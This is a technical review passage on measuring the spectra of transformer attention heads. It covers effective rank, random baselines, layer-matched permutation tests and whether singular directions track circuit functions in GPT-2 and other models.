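Several studies from 2026 find that keys are more concentrated than values. *SD-Cache* (2026) measured both in every head of Qwen3-4B on 12 documents, after subtracting each document's mean vector. Reaching 90% of the variance took a median of 43 of the 128 directions for keys and 77 for values. Random data of the same size took 103, so the values were closer to random data than to the keys. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) found that reproducing the values in one layer of Mistral-7B to within 10% took 126 of the 128 directions, while the keys could be compressed substantially. *SPECTRA* (2026) gives keys a smaller share of its memory budget for the same reason.

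Part of the gap is already in the weights. *STAR-KV* (2026) finds that reducing the key and value weight matrices to the same rank causes a relative error at least as large in the value weights as in the key weights.

Abdali and colleagues found a similar gap after weighting the keys by the queries and the values by the attention they receive. To keep 99.7% of the squared strength in the language model Phi-4-14B, they needed about 65 directions for keys and 127 for values. By default, their method sets the rank by the head that needs the most directions, so a typical head may need fewer. In the SmolLM2-135M head, the leading direction held about 67% of the squared strength for the weighted keys but 36% for the weighted values.

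Some of these figures are more informative than others about what a head does. The spectrum of the raw keys, like that of W_K, depends partly on the arbitrary split between W_Q and W_K. Weighting the keys by the queries removes this dependence, because the result has the same spectrum as the attention scores. AttSVD's weighting of the values does not remove the equivalent dependence on the split between W_V and W_O. Only the spectrum of the OV matrix, or of outputs recorded after W_O, would be a fair counterpart. QK and OV measurements do seem to need separate comparisons, since a difference between the two may reflect what all heads have in common.

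### Why a high output rank can indicate specialisation

Xu takes a high output rank as a sign of specialisation because a head that attends to relevant content retrieves different vectors in different prompts, so its outputs spread over many directions. A head that attends to a default position, such as the first token, retrieves nearly the same vector in every prompt, so its outputs lie in nearly one direction even if its weights allow more.

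In studies of weights, a low effective rank is the sign of specialisation instead, so the two approaches classify some heads in opposite ways. If a head's OV matrix has rank one, the head can only write multiples of a single vector, so its outputs also have an effective rank of 1. This head is as specialised as possible by the weight measure and as unspecialised as possible by Xu's. A head that copies whichever name it attends to needs an OV matrix with many directions to keep the names distinct, and on prompts with varied names its outputs will have a high effective rank. It therefore counts as specialised by Xu's measure but not by the weight measure. "Specialised" means limited to a few operations in studies of weights and responsive to content in Xu's work.

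Output rank also depends on the prompts. If every prompt contained the same name in the same context, even a perfect copying head would write nearly the same vector each time, and its output rank would be close to 1.

Unlike Xu, *E06 — PCA Dimensionality*, also from the Mechanistic Validity catalogue, takes low dimensionality in head activations to suggest a simple and potentially interpretable operation. It also subtracts the mean activation first, which Xu does not, and this can reverse the result. Suppose a head with 32 dimensions writes the same vector in every prompt, plus random noise with 1% of that vector's squared length, spread evenly over all the dimensions. Without centring, its outputs have an effective rank of about 1.09, so the head appears to do almost nothing. Subtracting the mean leaves only the noise, which has an effective rank of 32, so the head appears to use every direction.

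A high output rank is not enough to show that a head has learned anything either. In the Pythia language models, Xu found that heads in the first layer started training with an effective rank of about 60, because their attention was still random, and later fell to between 2 and 30. To favour heads whose outputs stay varied, Xu adds up the effective rank R over the saved stages of training:

score = Σₜ max(Rₜ − 1, 0) × Δ log(tokensₜ)

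The last factor is the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens since the previous stage, so each doubling of the training data counts equally. The maximum has no effect, because effective rank is never below 1, so it does not serve Xu's purpose of stopping noisy values at the start of training from dominating. Only the head's lower values later in training can offset a high starting value.

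### The 51-million-parameter experiment

Xu's most detailed test uses a model with eight layers of 16 heads, trained on simple stories. Some training texts included a phrase such as "The secret code is", followed by one of 512 codewords, and later a question asking for the code. At each stage of training, Xu recorded each head's output at the question in 2,000 prompts, which gave a 2,000 × 32 matrix for each head.

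Four heads in the first layer (3, 6, 14 and 15) had effective ranks of 1.6 to 2.7 at training step 400, when the model had only just begun to solve the task, and reached 21.7 to 24.7 by steps 800 to 1,000. The next highest head reached 14.6. Xu also found that, from the question, these four heads put 14% to 27% of their attention on the earlier codeword, while no other head in that layer put more than 6% there. This supports the explanation that their outputs became varied because they had learned to find the codeword.

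Setting heads' outputs to zero at step 4,000 had the following effects:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the code task | General language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Head 15 only | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| Control set: 0, 1, 5 and 7 | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 in the first layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the control set raised the general loss almost as much as removing the four selected heads, but it did not reduce accuracy on the task. This is good evidence that the four heads matter specifically for retrieving the code, and that a rise in output rank identified them correctly in this model.

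It is weaker evidence for the time-integrated score, because Xu did not use that score to choose the heads. Xu chose them by the difference between each head's highest and lowest effective rank during steps 200 to 1,000, when the model learned the task. Xu describes the method as needing no task labels, and it does not use the correct answers, but it does use prompts designed for the task, the position of the question and a period chosen to match the rise in accuracy. Xu also recorded the outputs before W_O, so their spectrum depends partly on the particular way the OV matrix is divided between W_V and W_O.

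### Whether the heads differ between training runs

Xu trained the model with six random seeds, which set its starting weights. The heads above come from seed 42. With the other five seeds, the method instead selected heads in layers 5 to 7 (counting from zero). According to one figure caption, removing the heads selected for one seed has no effect in another seed's model. If so, the method would have found the particular heads that each model relies on.

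Xu's results for seed 271 contradict this. Its model had an accuracy of 0.526 at step 2,000, so it had only partly learned the task. Removing the four heads selected for that model reduced accuracy to 0.273, while removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer, the set selected for seed 42, reduced it to 0.251. Xu acknowledges in the text that seed 42's heads matter in both models. The caption is right about the reverse case, as removing seed 271's heads from seed 42's model had almost no effect. The caption also gives the drop for seed 42 as about 0.96 to 0.20, but the table has 0.843 to 0.151. The paper is a single-author preprint, and these inconsistencies are a reason to rely on its tables rather than its summary claims.

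The result for seed 271 suggests that the method can miss important heads. No first-layer head in that model changed enough in effective rank to be selected, yet removing four of them did as much damage as removing the selected heads. The selected heads also did not stand out clearly, since their effective ranks varied by only 9 to 11 during training, while Xu reports variation of up to 14 among unselected heads.

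It is also surprising that the same four head numbers matter in both models. The heads in a layer have no natural order and each seed gives them different starting weights, so we would not expect head 3 in one model to correspond to head 3 in another. There are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. One possible explanation is that removing almost any four first-layer heads would harm seed 271's model. Xu reports that removing a random set from layers 6 and 7 left accuracy at 0.518, but does not report the same test for the first layer. Without that control, the drop of 0.28 shows that the first layer matters in this model, but not that these four heads are special.

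## Comparing circuit heads with background heads

Analyses of weight spectra also need the control missing from Xu's first-layer test. A low effective rank in a circuit head is little evidence of specialisation unless comparable heads outside the circuit have higher effective ranks.

### The protocol and its missing results

Mechanistic Validity, which sets out the comparison, is a project website and not a peer-reviewed publication. It organises existing methods for testing claims about circuits and introduces no new measurement methods. The comparison starts from a circuit that earlier causal tests have identified, and the researcher makes it separately for QK and OV matrices:

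difference = mean effective rank of circuit heads − mean effective rank of background heads

Mechanistic Validity interprets a negative difference as a sign of a simpler transformation. It pairs effective rank with the local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of the function that the trained weights compute. Calculating this coefficient involves sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how the model's loss changes. Unlike effective rank, the coefficient depends on data as well as weights, so the two measures may disagree.

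Mechanistic Validity's page on singular value decomposition uses a looser criterion, under which any distinctive spectrum among the circuit heads supports the causal findings and a flat spectrum in every head does not. A higher effective rank in the circuit could therefore also count as support. A researcher should choose between the two criteria before seeing the data, because testing for a lower mean at the 5% level and then for a higher one at the same level gives about a 10% chance of finding a difference where none exists.

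The site gives commands for running the comparison on two tasks, indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, but no results. Nobody seems to have published the group difference in weight spectra for these or any other circuits, or even reported whether circuit heads have the lower mean. The idea that lower values indicate simplicity is therefore still a hypothesis about circuits.

Some of the site's details also need checking against the original papers. The entropy-based definition of effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli, but the site credits it to "Roy & Bhatt" and a work on curvature. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object circuit reports that removing head 9.9 alone changes the logit difference by about 1.2 points, whereas Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.2 points.

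### What a head with random weights would score

Before training, a head's weights are independent random numbers. Its 64 directions are still not equally strong, because chance makes some stronger than others. The participation ratio of such a head follows from how much its squared singular values vary. If their mean is m and their variance is s², the definition gives

participation ratio = (64m)² / (64(m² + s²)) = 64 / (1 + v), where v = s²/m²

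To find v for the query weights alone, suppose that each entry of the 64-by-768 matrix W_Q has mean 0 and variance 1. Up to a constant factor, its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ / 768. Each diagonal entry is an average of 768 squares, so it is close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is an average of 768 products of unrelated numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/768. The eigenvalues have the same mean as the diagonal entries, which is 1. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, which is about 1 + 64/768 per row. The eigenvalues therefore have a variance of about 64/768, or 1/12.

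The squared singular values of the QK matrix are the eigenvalues of (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ). After scaling, each of the two factors is the identity matrix plus random errors, and

(I + E_Q)(I + E_K) ≈ I + E_Q + E_K

The two sets of errors are independent, so their variances add up, and v is about 2 × 64/768, or 1/6. This gives

participation ratio ≈ 64 / (1 + 2 × 64/768) ≈ 55

Including the terms omitted from this derivation lowers the result only from 54.9 to 54.7. The OV matrix has factors of the same shape, so it has the same baseline.

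The random baseline for effective rank is higher. When the shares are nearly even, their entropy is about v/2 = 1/12 below its maximum, so the effective rank is about 64 × exp(−1/12), or 59. By random-matrix theory, the largest squared singular value is about twice the mean, so the top share is about 2/64.

| Measure | 64 equal directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 64 | about 59 |
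| Participation ratio | 64 | about 55 |
| Top singular value share | 0.016 | about 0.03 |

An untrained head would have a participation ratio of 55 and a somewhat higher effective rank. This baseline also helps interpret differences between groups. If the mean effective rank were 57 for circuit heads and 58 for background heads, both groups would have nearly random spectra, and neither would be simple in any useful sense.

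*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* gets its random baseline by simulating heads with the same dimensions as GPT-2's. The simulated spectrum is somewhat wider than predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard formula for a single random matrix. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the second factor doubles the variance.

The derivation requires the entries to be independent and have equal variance, but they need not be normally distributed. Another way to get a baseline is to shuffle the entries of each trained weight matrix and recompute the measures. Shuffling preserves any unusually large weights but destroys their arrangement. One can also run the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* lists an untrained-model baseline, a control on other tasks, and repeats across random seeds among the things a researcher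 needs to interpret a score.

A head whose score matches the baseline may still have learned a lot, because training can change which directions the head reads from and writes to while leaving their relative strengths about the same.

### Measured weight spectra of trained models

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* finds that most of GPT-2's QK matrices have participation ratios close to the prediction for random matrices, and that the most concentrated heads are mainly in the early layers. Heads in the same layer also differ widely. In the first layer, some have almost random spectra, while others have one or two directions far stronger than the rest.

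These findings are reliable only in outline. The post is unfinished, and it describes a trend up to about layer 18 in a GPT-2 model that has 12 layers. It also says that the participation ratio dips towards the middle layers, that spectral entropy is lowest in the early layers, and that the two follow the same pattern. These claims about the layer averages can't all be right, though several of the plots clearly show the concentration of individual early heads.

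The post compares GPT-2 with LLaMA, Mistral and the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and finds that larger models have more concentrated QK matrices, with participation ratios further below the head dimension. The random baseline tends to move the other way, which probably makes this trend more striking. A random head of dimension 64 in a model of width 768 has a participation ratio of 86% of the maximum. With a head dimension of 128 and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 128/(1 + 2 × 128/4096), or about 120, which is 94% of the maximum. Shape alone therefore can't explain a lower ratio in the wider model.

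The post interprets the trend as consistent with heads becoming more specialised in larger models. It does not test this by ablating heads or examining what they attend to, so it provides evidence only that the weights become more concentrated. It also covers only QK matrices and does not separate circuit heads from background heads.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found mean effective ranks fairly close to 64 in GPT-2 small. They calculated these from the plain singular values of the separate weight matrices, not of their products, and they plot the means without giving their values.

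Those averages aren't very informative, because a mean close to 64 is what one would expect without any training. By the derivation above, the squared singular values of a random 64-by-768 matrix have a relative variance of 1/12. Taking square roots reduces the relative variance to about a quarter of that, so the plain-value effective rank of a random factor is about 63. One can't tell from the text whether the trained matrices are below this value on average. The lower values of some output matrices are better evidence of learned structure. However, rescaling W_V against W_O can change the spectrum of either, so a concentrated output matrix doesn't imply a concentrated OV matrix.

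### Layer depth and group size

The early layers contain most of GPT-2's concentrated heads, but few of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification:

| Layers | Circuit heads | Background heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3 | 33 |
| 3–5 | 5 | 31 |
| 6–8 | 5 | 31 |
| 9–11 | 13 | 23 |

Half of the circuit heads are in the last three layers, compared with about a fifth of the background heads. A plain difference in means therefore compares mostly late heads with a more even mixture, which would tend to make the circuit look diffuse. Suppose every head in layers 0 to 2 had an effective rank of 50 and every other head had 57, whether or not it was in the circuit. The circuit mean would be 56.2 and the background mean 55.0. If circuit heads were slightly more concentrated than their neighbours, this depth effect could hide it. For a task whose circuit was mainly in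 the early layers, depth would instead make the circuit look concentrated.

The circuit group is also small, so its mean is more sensitive to individual heads. If one of the 26 circuit heads has an effective rank of 10 instead of 55, the circuit mean falls by 1.7. The same change in one background head lowers the background mean by only 0.4. Reporting medians and individual values alongside the means would show whether one or two heads cause the difference.

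Chance also produces differences. If effective ranks have a standard deviation of 5 across heads, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

5 × √(1/26 + 1/118) ≈ 1.1

so a difference of less than about 2 would be unremarkable. Because the circuit group is so small, enlarging the background group would barely help. Even with infinitely many background heads, the standard error would only fall to about 1.0.

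A single mean also combines seven classes of head that do different things. If the previous token heads were concentrated and the name movers diffuse, their differences from the background could cancel out. Comparing each class with the background would avoid this, but some classes have only two or three heads, so only very large differences would be detectable.

### A permutation test within layers

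A permutation test can separate the effect of circuit membership from that of depth. The test randomly reassigns the label "circuit head" many times, keeping the number of circuit heads in each layer the same, and counts how often the random labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The random groups then have the same distribution across layers as the real circuit heads.

The following example uses invented effective ranks. A model has two layers of 12 heads each, and its circuit consists of six heads in the early layer and one in the late layer.

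| | Circuit heads | Background heads |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 38, 38, 38, 42, 42, 42 | 38, 38, 38, 42, 42, 42 |
| Late layer | 56 | five at 54, one at 56, five at 58 |
| Mean, early layer | 40 | 40 |
| Mean, late layer | 56 | 56 |
| Mean, both layers | 42.3 | 50.4 |

The raw difference is −8.1, so by the protocol's rule the circuit carries out a much simpler transformation than the rest of the model. A permutation test that ignores layers seems to confirm this. Of the 346,104 ways to choose 7 heads out of 24, only 6,736 (1.9%) give a circuit mean of 42.3 or less. Counting differences at least this large in either direction raises the figure to 4.1%. Both are below the usual 5% threshold.

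But within each layer, circuit heads and background heads have the same mean. The test should therefore compare the circuit with every set of six heads from the early layer and one from the late layer. Of these 11,088 sets, 5,944 (54%) have a mean at least as low as the circuit's. Their average raw difference is −8.1, the same as the circuit's. This difference is therefore expected for any circuit with six early heads and one late head, so the low mean comes from which layers the heads are in, not from their role in the task.

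In a real model, reporting the difference after matching by layer is clearer. One subtracts the background mean from the circuit mean in each layer, then averages the results, weighting each layer by its number of circuit heads. In the example this gives 0. In GPT-2 small, layer 1 has no heads in the indirect object circuit, so it is excluded, while layer 10 has six circuit heads and six background heads and receives the most weight.

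The GPT-2 circuit has about 10²⁰ possible relabellings within layers, too many to list, but a random sample of 10,000 is enough. If the real difference is more extreme than all but 100 of the sampled differences, the p-value is about 0.01. Two matrices and two measures make at least four tests, so the threshold for each should be stricter than 5%. A simple correction is to divide 5% by four, which gives 1.25%.

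Matching by layer reduces precision only slightly here. If heads in the same layer have a standard deviation of 5, the matched difference has a standard error of about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the unmatched one. A difference would still need to be about 2.3 to pass a single test at the 5% level. A null result would therefore rule out large differences between circuit and background heads, but not small ones.

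### Which heads count as the circuit

The permutation test takes the list of circuit heads as given, but researchers disagree about which heads belong on it. *Mechanistic Validity* cites Méloux and colleagues, who found other circuits for indirect object identification that use different heads but perform comparably. It also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that the original circuit reproduces 87% of the model's behaviour under mean ablation but less than 50% under other methods. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that more precise tests show the original circuit to be much less faithful than first claimed, and argues that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined.

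Researchers who start from the same circuit can still divide the heads into considerably different groups. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 among the duplicate token heads because 0.5 scored highest in their measurements. They also labelled additional previous token and induction heads that scored in the top ten for their type. This gave them 36 labelled heads, so a comparison based on their list would have 108 background heads instead of 118. Dropping Wang and colleagues' eight backup name movers would leave 18 circuit heads and shift the circuit towards earlier layers, with only 5 of the 18 in the last three layers, compared with 13 of the original 26.

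Repeating the comparison with each of these lists would be sensible. If the matched difference kept its sign and rough size with 18, 26 and 36 heads, the choice of list would matter less. If the difference appeared with only one list, it would depend on a choice that the causal evidence does not settle.

The method researchers used to find the circuit also matters. Mechanistic Validity reports that a weight-based classifier and attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching, selected almost entirely different components. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets, the number of components in both divided by the number in either, was about 0. For the indirect object circuit, the site's case study estimates a similarity of 0.61 between patching and weight analysis, but according to the same page, nobody has reported a systematic comparison, so the estimate is weak evidence.

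If a method uses the weights to choose the circuit, that choice may partly cause any difference in weight spectra between circuit and background heads. A classifier that tends to select heads with concentrated spectra will produce a concentrated circuit, whatever those heads do. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by path patching, which does not use spectra, so their list of heads is suitable for this test. They did use the OV weights of the name movers to check what those heads copy, but only after patching had identified them.

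The background heads also include heads that matter for other tasks and perhaps some that do very little. A difference could therefore mean only that useful heads differ from idle ones, whatever their task. Adding heads from the subject-verb agreement circuit as a third group would help to distinguish this explanation from a task-specific one. If both circuits differed from the remaining heads by the same amount, the spectrum would be a sign of general usefulness.

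### How preparation and architecture change the spectra

Layer normalisation multiplies each of the 768 coordinates by a learned factor, its gain, before a head reads them. An analyst can fold these gains into W_Q, W_K and W_V or leave them out. Folding them in is the better default, because the head's attention scores and outputs depend on them, but it changes the spectrum and the random baseline. In the formula for the QK baseline, the width 768 becomes

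effective width = (Σ gⱼ²)² / Σ gⱼ⁴

where gⱼ is the gain of coordinate j. If half of the gains were close to zero and the rest were equal, the effective width would be 384, and the baseline participation ratio would fall from 55 to 48. Every head in the layer would then look more concentrated for a reason that has nothing to do with its own weights. Because heads in a layer share the same gains, comparing them within layers removes much of this effect.

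Updating the software can change this choice without the analyst noticing. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, TransformerLens folded the gains by default in the June 2025 version they used. Version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustments, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader. A script that calls the default loader may therefore give different effective ranks for the same model depending on the version.

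Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much these adjustments change the composition score, but not how much they change effective rank. They listed the 60 strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small with and without the adjustments, and only 16 connections were on both lists. The query and key weights were the most sensitive, so the adjustments may also affect QK spectra more than OV spectra. A published comparison should state whether it used folded weights, and ideally give results with and without folding.

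Rotary position embeddings are a problem only for QK matrices, which in these models depend on the distance between the two tokens. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates. Suppose that in one pair, the query and key weights both have strength 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. At a distance of zero, the combined strengths are 1 and 0.01, so the effective rank is close to 1. At a distance that rotates the pair by a quarter turn, each strong axis lines up with a weak one, so the combined strengths are both 0.1 and the effective rank is 2.

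For a previous token head in a rotary model, the natural choice is the QK matrix for a distance of one token. Other heads attend over many distances, so their average effective rank over those distances would be more representative than the value at zero. The random baseline is the same at every distance because rotating random weights leaves them just as random.

Many recent models also have groups of heads that share one set of key and value weights. If the shared key weights are concentrated, the QK matrices of all the heads in the group will tend to be concentrated too, so these heads are not independent observations. Yamagiwa and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where shared weights produced many ties in their scores. A permutation test that treats such heads as independent can make a difference look more certain than it is. It is safer to reassign labels only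 within each group. Groups with only circuit heads or only background heads then contribute nothing to the test, which leaves fewer heads to compare.

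## What a concentrated spectrum shows

A head whose QK matrix has rank one applies a single rule to every pair of tokens:

score = σ (x_i · u)(v · x_j)

The amount of u in the attending token determines how strongly the head prefers tokens with a large amount of v, and nothing else about either token affects the head's attention scores. If the OV matrix also has rank one, the head reads a single quantity from the attended token and writes multiples of a single vector. Such a head cannot do a second, unrelated job, because that would require another direction.

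This is the best case for inferring specialisation from a concentrated spectrum. A trained head with a concentrated spectrum still has its weaker directions, so extending the inference to it takes four premises:

1. A head with few strong directions carries out few operations.
2. The strongest directions are the ones that the head uses.
3. Each direction carries one function.
4. A single head is the right unit to describe.

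In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a small artificial model in which all four hold. Each token's vector is a sum of features, which are directions that represent properties. They trained a head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the matching singular vectors pointed along the two features.

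A larger version of the model has 20 pairs of features, with target scores that fall evenly from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. Each pair got its own direction, and the singular values followed the targets. If 20 singular values were exactly proportional to the targets and the rest were zero, the effective rank would be about 16. Effective rank is therefore a fair estimate of how many feature pairs the head detects in this model. But the model has only one head, which only has to detect feature pairs, and there are fewer pairs than dimensions. These conditions may not hold in language models.

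### Few directions can carry many operations

Directions and operations are hard to match one to one because a head can write different amounts along the same direction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) studied how the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small steer name mover head 9.9 away from the repeated name. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 terms and measured how strongly each term feeds into the name mover's QK matrix. In head 8.6, one term scored five standard deviations above the average.

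They then set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the name mover's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring of the 64 terms in an S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

That direction can carry more than one signal. When Merullo and colleagues scaled the output of head 8.10 one way along it, the name mover attended less to whichever name came first, and scaling it the opposite way made the name mover attend less to the second name.

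They also tested prompts that list several objects, repeat all but one, and leave the model to name the missing one. Changing one direction could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Changing three directions together let them select the objects in between, with a separate region of the three-dimensional space for each position in the list. The regions began to break up at nine or ten objects. Choosing the region that matched the correct answer raised the model's accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%.

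One could describe these three directions as carrying out one operation (indexing a list) or about ten (one for each position). A spectrum doesn't show which description is better. The number of directions limits how many independent quantities a head can pass on, but one quantity can carry several meanings. In the artificial model, when there were more pairs of features than the head had dimensions, some pairs shared directions. Conversely, an operation as simple as copying can need many directions.

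That limit is set by ordinary rank, not effective rank, since a head with the spiked spectrum can still use its 63 weaker directions.

### Heads often use weaker directions

A direction's contribution to an attention score depends on the tokens as well as on the singular value:

cₖ = (x_i · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_j)

Franco and colleagues calculated these contributions for the heads that an earlier study had linked to indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. To measure preference for the attended token and not just size, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from its score. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

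Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, reached a similar result by a different method. For every singular direction in GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, they learned a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the direction to keep. They trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions on a task while keeping few directions. The selected directions preserved the predictions substantially better than those with the largest singular values did.

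Their analysis of name mover head 9.6 suggests one reason. Its strongest direction responds very strongly to the first token of the text and hardly at all to the rest. The directions that respond to names are the seventh and twenty-eighth strongest. The head's top singular value share would therefore measure its response to the first token, not to names.

Ahmad and colleagues found similar first-token directions in other heads, including head 10.0, regardless of the task. Heads commonly attend to the first token when there is no useful information to move, so a large top singular value share may partly reflect how a head stays idle. It is worth checking what the leading direction responds to before treating it as the head's speciality.

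The useful directions sometimes rank near the top by singular value. The ones that Merullo and colleagues identified in heads 8.10, 8.6 and 7.9 are the second, third and seventh strongest in their OV matrices. Singular values therefore give some indication of which directions these heads use, but the strongest direction is not the main channel to the name mover in any of the three.

### Sparse use of a broad spectrum

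A head can also use very few directions on a given task without having a concentrated spectrum. The clearest evidence comes from the work by Franco and Crovella on attention scores in GPT-2 small, which usually rest on a few directions. They used 256 indirect object prompts and counted only cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token other than the first in the prompt. The number of directions varied with the head's role:

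| Head | Role | Directions used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token head | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | About six, consistently |
| 9.9 | Name mover | A larger set, with some directions recurring |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | A broad set |

These differences are plausible because detecting that one token comes just before another may take only one feature, whereas detecting that two tokens are identical means comparing them along many directions. The counts were also low on 256 short excerpts of ordinary text, so the prompts for this task are not the only cause.

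However, the counting rule makes these counts look smaller. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and count what remains. If a head's contributions were 10, 9, 8, −8 and −9, the last four would cancel, leaving a count of one even though all five are large. A low count therefore shows that a few directions are enough to add up to the score, but the other contributions may still be large.

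The later work on Pythia-160M avoids this problem by using a measure in which positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. Multiplied by the number of directions, it becomes

contributing directions = (Σ |cₖ|)² / Σ cₖ²

This is the participation ratio of plain shares, applied to the contributions to one score instead of the singular values of the matrix.

This count needs a baseline too. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong directions and the two tokens have independent, normally distributed components along them. Each contribution is then a product of two random numbers, with a mean size of 2/π if its mean square is 1. The count is about 64 × (2/π)², or 26, without any learned match between the head and its inputs. The examples below show how far the count can differ from effective rank:

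| Weight spectrum | Product of the two tokens' components | Effective rank | Contributing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 equal directions | Nonzero along one direction only | 64 | 1 |
| 64 equal directions | Random along every direction | 64 | about 26 |
| Spiked spectrum | 7.94 times smaller along the strongest direction than along each of the others | 15.9 | 64 |

The head in the first row has the most diffuse spectrum possible but uses a single direction, while the head in the last row has a much more concentrated spectrum but uses all its directions equally.

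Franco and colleagues tested whether the spectrum explains sparse use. They randomly rotated the singular vectors of Pythia's heads while leaving the singular values, and therefore the effective rank and top share, unchanged. Contributions computed with the original vectors became much sparser during training, but those computed with the rotated vectors did not. This means the sparsity must come from how the singular vectors line up with the tokens.

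GPT-2 leads to the same conclusion. Most of its QK matrices have participation ratios close to those of random matrices, as described in the previous section, yet many of its attention scores depend on only a few directions. Circuit heads could therefore use far fewer directions on a task than background heads do, even if both groups have the same average effective rank. Plotting each head's effective rank against the number of directions it uses would show whether a concentrated spectrum predicts sparse use.

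#### Selecting directions by their effect on the answer

Experiments that change only some of a head's directions show that sparse use of those directions matters for behaviour. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how Meta's Llama-70B picks an item from a list. One prompt might ask for the fruit in a list and another for the vehicle in a different list. The researchers copied the query vectors of selected heads, which they call filter heads, from the first prompt into the second and checked whether the model then named the fruit in the second list. With 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, this worked in 86.3% of 512 examples.

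They then learned which singular directions of the QK matrices to copy, leaving the rest of each query unchanged. Copying only the selected directions of the filter heads worked in 76.6% of examples. It also worked in 75.2% of examples that asked for a person's profession, although they had chosen the directions using examples about types of object.

The other directions probably contribute less than the drop from 86.3% to 76.6% suggests. For the higher figure, the researchers averaged each query over several versions of the prompt, which they report adds 7 to 10 points. They did not average when copying selected directions. Without averaging, copying the whole query would probably have worked in about 76% to 79% of cases, so the selected directions seem to carry nearly all the information about what to look for.

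The selection only approximates what each head needs, though. Copying selected directions from all the model's heads reduced success to 62.7%, and leaving out the later layers raised it to 81.1%, so some of the selected directions were evidently doing harm. The analysis also ignores Llama's rotary position embeddings, a reasonable simplification here because these heads depend little on position.

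Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that filtering relies on low-rank subspaces rather than the heads' full capacity. They selected the directions that the task needs by effect on the answer, not by singular value, so the result is compatible with a broad QK spectrum.

The same distinction applies to the directions that Ahmad and colleagues kept in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Directions kept | Agreement with the full model's answers |
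|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 8.7% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 86% |
| Choosing a later year or larger number | 4.8% | 33% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as minimal, but the last row hardly supports this. The method also keeps the remaining directions of the OV matrices and MLP layers and feeds them activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, so they can still supply whatever the two prompts have in common. The small percentages therefore measure how many directions distinguish one answer from the other, not how many the model needs to produce text.

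Ahmad and colleagues also state that the QK matrices have an "effective rank" of 64, by which they mean ordinary rank.

### Whether each direction has one function

Training gives a theoretical reason to expect the QK matrix's singular vectors to match features. To score a pair of features highly, training pushes the matrix to map the attended feature onto the attending one. To keep other scores low, it also pushes the result away from all other features. If the matrix maps the attended feature to a multiple of the attending one, and its transpose maps the attending feature to a multiple of the attended one, the two features are by definition a pair of singular vectors.

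Franco and colleagues prove that the match between a head's singular vectors and the model's features is exact when the head detects one pair of features and the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. The match is approximate when the features overlap only slightly. They also prove that the features become perpendicular if the model is penalised for interference between them and the head's weights are fixed. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can match several features only if those features are perpendicular too.

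The argument is weaker when singular values are equal or nearly equal. If two directions have exactly the same strength, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span are equally valid singular vectors, so the ones the decomposition returns need not be the ones that carry features. The 20-pair example avoids such ties because every pair has a different target score. In a head with a nearly random spectrum, neighbouring singular values can be close together, and a function may be spread over several singular directions. The premise is most plausible for a direction whose singular value is much larger than the others, as in a concentrated spectrum.

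For trained models, the largest test comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced which earlier components cause a head to attend to a token and which singular directions carry the signal. Across three tasks, most signals used a single direction. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second step tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often for those texts than for random ones. The following shares passed a statistical test:

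| Model | Signals tested | Share with a valid description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% |

This is a lenient test, because a description can pass without covering everything that a signal does. A signal can also fail because the description was poor, so the 37% to 69% of signals that failed do not necessarily have several functions. Still, the result only partially supports the premise, and supports it least in the largest model. Three models that differ in many ways are too few to attribute that weaker support to size.

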